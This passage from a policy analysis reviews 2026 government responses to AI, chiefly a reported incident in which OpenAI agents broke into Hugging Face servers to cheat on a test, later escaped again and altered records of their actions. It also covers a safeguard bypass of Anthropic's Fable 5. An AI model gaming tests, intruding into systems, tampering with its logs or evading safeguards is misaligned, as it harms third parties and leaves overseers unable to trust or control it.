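| Illinois audit law | July 6 | None; it came first |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft June 4, bill July 23 | Older in origin; changed in November |
| FTC investigation | Public in September | Began earlier; now covers the break-ins |
| House bill on AI agents | September 3 | Direct response |
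| Hawley's inquiry | September 10 | Direct response |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Partly a response |
| Federal practices for AI incidents | October 16 | Probably a response |
| California's lawsuit | November 16 | Direct response |

The direct responses are inquiries, a bill that has not passed, and a lawsuit. The one statute in the table came first.

### States, courts and the November election

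States and private groups have asked for stronger remedies than Congress has. In September, Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This is the closest American response to licensing, though it would apply to only one company. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, but their cases concern what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, not the break-ins.

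California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. It wants fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California also seeks an injunction, which could matter much more because it might put the company's testing under court supervision. That could take years, and OpenAI would have many chances to appeal.

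Virginia's governor instead ordered a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks, with briefings at least every three months and an exercise at least once a year, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The order also mentions AI systems that build their own successors.

The midterm elections on November 3 may matter more than any of these. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about rogue agents rather than local data centers. But *Plan A* relied on an election in 2028 to turn worry about AI into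 policy, and something like that may have begun two years early.

On November 19, before the new Congress began, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would preserve stricter state laws, many of which the July version would have overridden. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That cutoff is ten times ControlAI's threshold for a training license and a hundred times MIRI's ceiling.

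More than two dozen House members from both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to quickly ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and advise Congress what to do. The checklist memo had recommended this kind of preparation, which is sensible after the confusion of July.

The new majority will still face a president who prefers self-policing. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill for federal audits may win that many, since Hawley and others have supported holding AI companies responsible, but a bill for a national halt almost certainly could not.

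Suspected espionage drew a more definite response from Congress. After newspapers reported in late October that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers a Chinese intelligence asset, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to the annual defense bill. This fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that a spy scandal would give every member of Congress a strong opinion. The result so far is a push for export controls, which would slow China and leave American companies free to keep developing AI.

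### Other governments

The July attack gave Beijing little reason to act, since an American company's agents had broken into another American company.

On September 25, after Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. China confirmed the dialogue under a different name. The channel resembles an early stage of MIRI's route to a treaty, in which the hard part, limits on training, would come next. Trump made his remark about brakes a day after the announcement.

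Also in September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list among the month's main decisions on AI. A call is easier to sign than a treaty, but it may be useful later, because governments that have publicly asked for control of these models will find it harder to argue that control is unnecessary.

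### The attack against the eight criteria

The Hugging Face attack can now serve as a worked example for the MIRI researchers' eight criteria. Leaving likelihood aside, the result is mixed.

| Criterion | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Timely | Yes |
| Visceral | Only for people who read the details |
| Sudden | The attack was; the news came slowly |
| Unexpected | For legislators more than for specialists |
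| Attributed to AI | Yes |
| Backlash | Weak, and mostly against OpenAI |
| Available response | Mild measures only |

The attack came early enough to serve as a warning, because engineers regained control and governments still have a chance to prevent something worse. Its source was also clear, because the company responsible announced that its agents had acted without human direction.

Its effect on the public was weaker. Nobody died or lost power, and few people outside the industry had any reason to visit Hugging Face that week. Striking details, such as agents calling themselves a swarm, giving one another orders and setting deadlines, appeared six weeks later in long technical reports. The news also came out in pieces from July to November, so people were never shocked all at once, and legislators who followed the story had time to get used to it.

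AI researchers were less surprised than legislators. They have known for at least a decade that a system may find a way to collect rewards without doing its task, and OpenAI's report illustrates this with an old boat-racing program that went around in circles to hit the same targets. But the scale and the cooperation did surprise the researchers.

Backlash is the most revealing case. People blamed AI for the attack, but the lawsuits accuse OpenAI of poor safeguards, and Hawley wants to make the company pay. Someone who accepts that account can want OpenAI to be more careful and still want more AI. This view is easier to hold because the agents broke into a server to cheat on a test, which sounds more like poor supervision than a threat to humanity. Opinion polls moved by only a few points.

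MIRI had a treaty ready and ControlAI had a bill, but no adequate response was "available" as the researchers use the word. The United States had never required a safety audit of an AI model, so officials had many easier measures to try first, and they chose the easiest. This supports the researchers' argument that governments usually exhaust easy policies before they consider drastic ones.

On these results, the attack was unlikely to cause a halt. Licensing should have had a better chance, but no licensing law followed either, most likely because the president opposed it. The researchers' criteria include well-placed advocates only as part of an available response, but here that part seems to have mattered more than several of the others. Under a different president, the same attack might have produced a federal licensing bill by October. Nobody can test this, but it suggests that estimates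 of how large an incident a plan requires should depend heavily on who is in power.

### What campaigners made of it

One of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, in a personal capacity, that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". If later models are better at avoiding detection, a year without a detected incident could mean either that they are safer or that they are hiding more successfully. A plan that relies on an incident might then never get one, even if the danger remains. OpenAI's agents already studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

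The accord sets no limit on what its signatories may train. The September bills to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had campaigned for, go much further, as does the monitoring of AI chips that MIRI wants.

Other groups chose narrower aims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group that works through the courts, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. It seeks only a court order, not money, forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" but admits that the breach was serious. Such intrusions are already illegal, but a judge could punish a company for violating the order much more quickly than through a new lawsuit.

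The Leadership Now Project, an organization of business leaders, has published proposals that go further than most of the bills in Congress. They include compulsory reporting of AI incidents, liability rules, and a government power to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. The power to halt deployment is also part of MIRI's off switch, and business leaders can support it without accepting MIRI's forecast of extinction. It would stop a company from selling a model, but it would not have applied to the July agents, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

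### A failed warning shot or a first step

One reading of these five months is that the warning shot failed. An AI company lost control of hundreds of agents, called it a warning to the world, and restarted its largest training run two days later. Another escape followed in September. The government's main response was a page of unenforceable promises, and on December 2 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. These events should make people less confident that a real loss of control would lead governments to halt advanced AI.

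Alternatively, the effects may still be coming. The accord's first deadline falls on December 31, the task force reports around February, and the new Congress meets in January with a bill, a caucus and many subpoenas ready. Five months is also a short time to pass a law. Even after September 11, Congress took a year to create the Department of Homeland Security. The Utah legislator whose bill the White House killed in February intends to try again, and he has since defeated a sitting senator of his own party.

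The evidence favors the second reading for modest measures. Incident reporting and outside audits had support in Congress before July, the break-ins gave their supporters a concrete case, and voters have elected people who promise to act. If these measures become law in 2027, the attack will deserve part of the credit, along with the election and the June draft. The first reading is much stronger for a halt. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed limiting training, and the bills that would do so currently have almost no chance in Britain or the United States.

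Delay also weakens a halt more than it weakens an audit law. An audit law would be about as useful in 2028 as in 2027. But at the rate MIRI uses, the computation needed for a given ability fell by about a third between the attack and early December, so a cap on training that would have been strict enough in July was too loose by then.

On the second reading, stronger measures could still follow if the first ones visibly fail. OpenAI's September escape was a small example. The company's own remedy did not work, and it responded with a longer pause. The accord will make similar failures easier to notice from January, when each signatory should have an outside auditor. If agents from an audited company then broke into a hospital or a bank, Clayton could no longer say that self-policing needed more time. Congress would already have a finished bill, the FRONTIER Act, but its supporters would have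 to explain why another round of audits would work better.

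## Moves toward state control of AI companies in 2026

The US government's most forceful actions against AI companies in 2026 came before the July break-ins. In February the defense secretary threatened to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms, and in June the Commerce Department issued an order that took two of the company's models off the market. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted that alarm about AI would bring the government into the AI labs, and these cases are the best test of that prediction so far.

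### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Philipp Dubach writes that its Claude was the first AI model the government authorized for classified networks. The company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused for months, according to Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026).

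Officials also had practical complaints. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinionated account of the court record, describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov for national security work but kept its two limits. After a disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation, officials grew more doubtful that the model would do what commanders asked. They worried that the AI had too many restraints, almost the opposite of what MIRI and ControlAI fear.

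On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to allow the military unrestricted access to Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt the model to military needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the military needed it. An official told Axios that talks continued only because "we need them and we need them now".

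The dispute was over contract terms, and it became serious because the product was so good. No accident, theft or leak preceded the ultimatum, which came more than four months before the July break-ins.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to raise production for the Korean War. Its main power lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct materials, services and facilities to national defense. Other parts let the government finance production and collect information from industry. The act doesn't let the government take ownership of a company, and its original power to requisition property expired in 1953.

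Hegseth's threat suited the act better than a licensing scheme would, because he wanted to secure a supply of AI, and Mark and Scher's doubts were about using the act to restrict it. But he also wanted the product changed. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, so Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a Claude without limits. The government could have replied that the model was the same and only the contract differed, though this reply would have been weaker for refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

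No court had settled the question. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the possible steps as unprecedented and likely to start a massive legal fight. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the act against American companies would destroy both parties' support for it, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A president who hoped to use the act in a real AI emergency would need that support, because Congress has to renew the act periodically.

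### The label and the courts

Hegseth chose the other penalty and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on February 27, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of the company's tools, according to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI soon announced its own deal with the Pentagon and claimed to have obtained every safety term Anthropic had wanted.

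The contract was worth about 0.05 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion value at the time, so losing it mattered little. The label could have done much more damage. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits*, every defense contractor would have to certify that it did not use Claude in its work. Anthropic said that eight of the ten largest American companies were customers. Investors do not seem to have panicked, since they valued the company at $965 billion in May.

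Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law that focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defense work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

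In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department gains control over OpenBrain by adding terms to its contract. Hegseth tried something similar with Anthropic, but the company refused, and the Pentagon lost some of its access to Claude. It could accept this because it had another supplier. Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* predict that the government will depend on one leading project, but when several companies offer good models, a defense secretary can change suppliers more easily than he can take one over.

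### Why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

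The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not directly ordered the company to cut off Americans. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days later, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and agencies had already regained access to Mythos 5. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and he had resisted.

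Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. But the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

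These accounts differ on how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic has published more detail, but it also had an interest in defending its product. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not specify the danger. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law with fair and transparent procedures.

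The settlement gave the government more access to Anthropic's work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listing the company's promises to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. Anthropic also offered officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

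The episode supports one part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the government to act after alarming demonstrations seen mainly by officials. In this case, a report led to a legal order within three days of the model's release, although nobody had been harmed. *AI 2027* was too pessimistic on this point, since officials in its scenario leave the dangerous Agent-3-mini on sale.

However, the government used an export law, which controlled who could use a finished model but not what the company trained next. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 for its own research and let only American employees use it, the order would have had almost no effect.

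### Government review before release

Ten days before the order against Fable, Trump signed a weaker executive order. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump postponed the signing on May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

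The version of the executive order that Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of hacking ability that help decide which models the scheme covers (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order explicitly creates no mandatory license or permit. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects the order to reports that new models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on a large scale, so a new capability seems to have prompted it.

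The administration soon asked for more than the order's text provides. On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers needed government clearance, while OpenAI says only that it had shared the names of its partners with the government. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

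OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But Fable 5 was still unavailable that week, and OpenAI's executives could see how a dispute with the administration might hurt the company. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* had similarly suggested that the order might be close to mandatory in practice.

This is the closest the United States came to licensing in 2026, and it happened without a new law from Congress. It is a poor substitute for ControlAI's regulator because companies do not need approval to train a model, the tests are secret, and no published standard determines when officials must refuse or agree. The White House could change its mind and end the arrangement or make it much stricter.

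### What followed the break-ins

After July, the White House Accord left the companies to supervise themselves, and the administration was quicker to create new offices than new powers. On November 5, a month after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department launched its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force could prosecute a spy who stole a model, but it does not set the compulsory security standards that Aschenbrenner wants for the laboratories.

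The government also has a project, the Genesis Mission, that sounds like Aschenbrenner's, but nothing in it would merge the companies or direct their research toward superintelligence. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI and the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up scientific research. Companies have pledged $2.4 billion in computing power, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a column calling for the mission to concentrate on curing cancer. That would cover about nine days of spending at the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, about $100 billion a year today.

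Calls for public ownership have come from several directions. A Senate bill from 2025 would have had the Energy Department study options for superintelligence that included "potential nationalization". In July 2026, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for wanting the government to own part of AI companies. In October, the left-wing journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026)). Aschenbrenner made almost the same argument about startups, although he was more worried about China than about billionaires. A shareholding that earns money for the Treasury is very different from a secret laboratory that the Pentagon directs, so these people do not form a coalition.

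### What moved officials

The February ultimatum came from a procurement dispute, while the June measures came mainly from fear that new models could help hackers. The administration rarely separated that fear from rivalry with China. Sobhan reports that officials worried about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies using the models. On the day the administration lifted the controls on Fable, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced systems to nuclear weapons. Rivalry with China helps explain why officials used an export law, but the models' hacking abilities better explain the timing because, unlike the rivalry, they were new in June.

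The break-ins led only to inquiries and promises, so the order against Fable is further evidence that a government can act faster in response to a dangerous ability than to a harmful incident. But this is a small sample from one administration, and the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act against the company in June.

Politicians can use a capability milestone to argue for a halt, as well as for a race or state control. In November, an Anthropic mathematician claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and Alexander Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Sanders responded with new demands for restraint, and that Ansari called for a pause and a ban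 on superintelligence. Sanders already supported a ban, so the news did not change his position.

### Scoring Aschenbrenner's political forecasts

Aschenbrenner expects The Project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so most of his forecasts still have up to two years to run.

| Forecast | Score in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somber mood in Washington, 2026 or 2027 | Partly met | Ratcliffe's nuclear comparison, but a president who dismisses the warnings |
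| Laboratories merge | Not yet due, no sign of it | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to sell shares to the public |
| Congress provides trillions | Not yet due, no sign of it | The chip subsidies of 2022 remain about $50 billion |
| Coalition of democracies | Not yet due, events moving the other way | The June order shut out allies' citizens too |
| Government project | Not yet due | Much more involvement, but no state-run laboratory |

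The coalition is the part of Aschenbrenner's scenario that has fared worst. In June, some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The administration also loosened the chip controls that Aschenbrenner wanted to tighten. According to Dubach, it approved 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a powerful chip to China in return for a 25 percent payment. In these decisions the administration treated AI as something to sell, whereas The Project would keep it within an alliance as a weapon.

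Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project is the hardest to judge because it was vague. Officials now test models in secret before release, and they have delayed one company's product and suspended another's. He could fairly call that heavy involvement, but private companies still choose what to train and own the resulting models.

His remaining forecasts may become less likely to come true over time. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which would add many thousands of investors with a claim to compensation if the government took over the company. Buying Anthropic alone at its May valuation would cost the government as much as nearly ten years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. A contract or an export order costs far less, so a president who wants control has little reason to ask Congress for the money.
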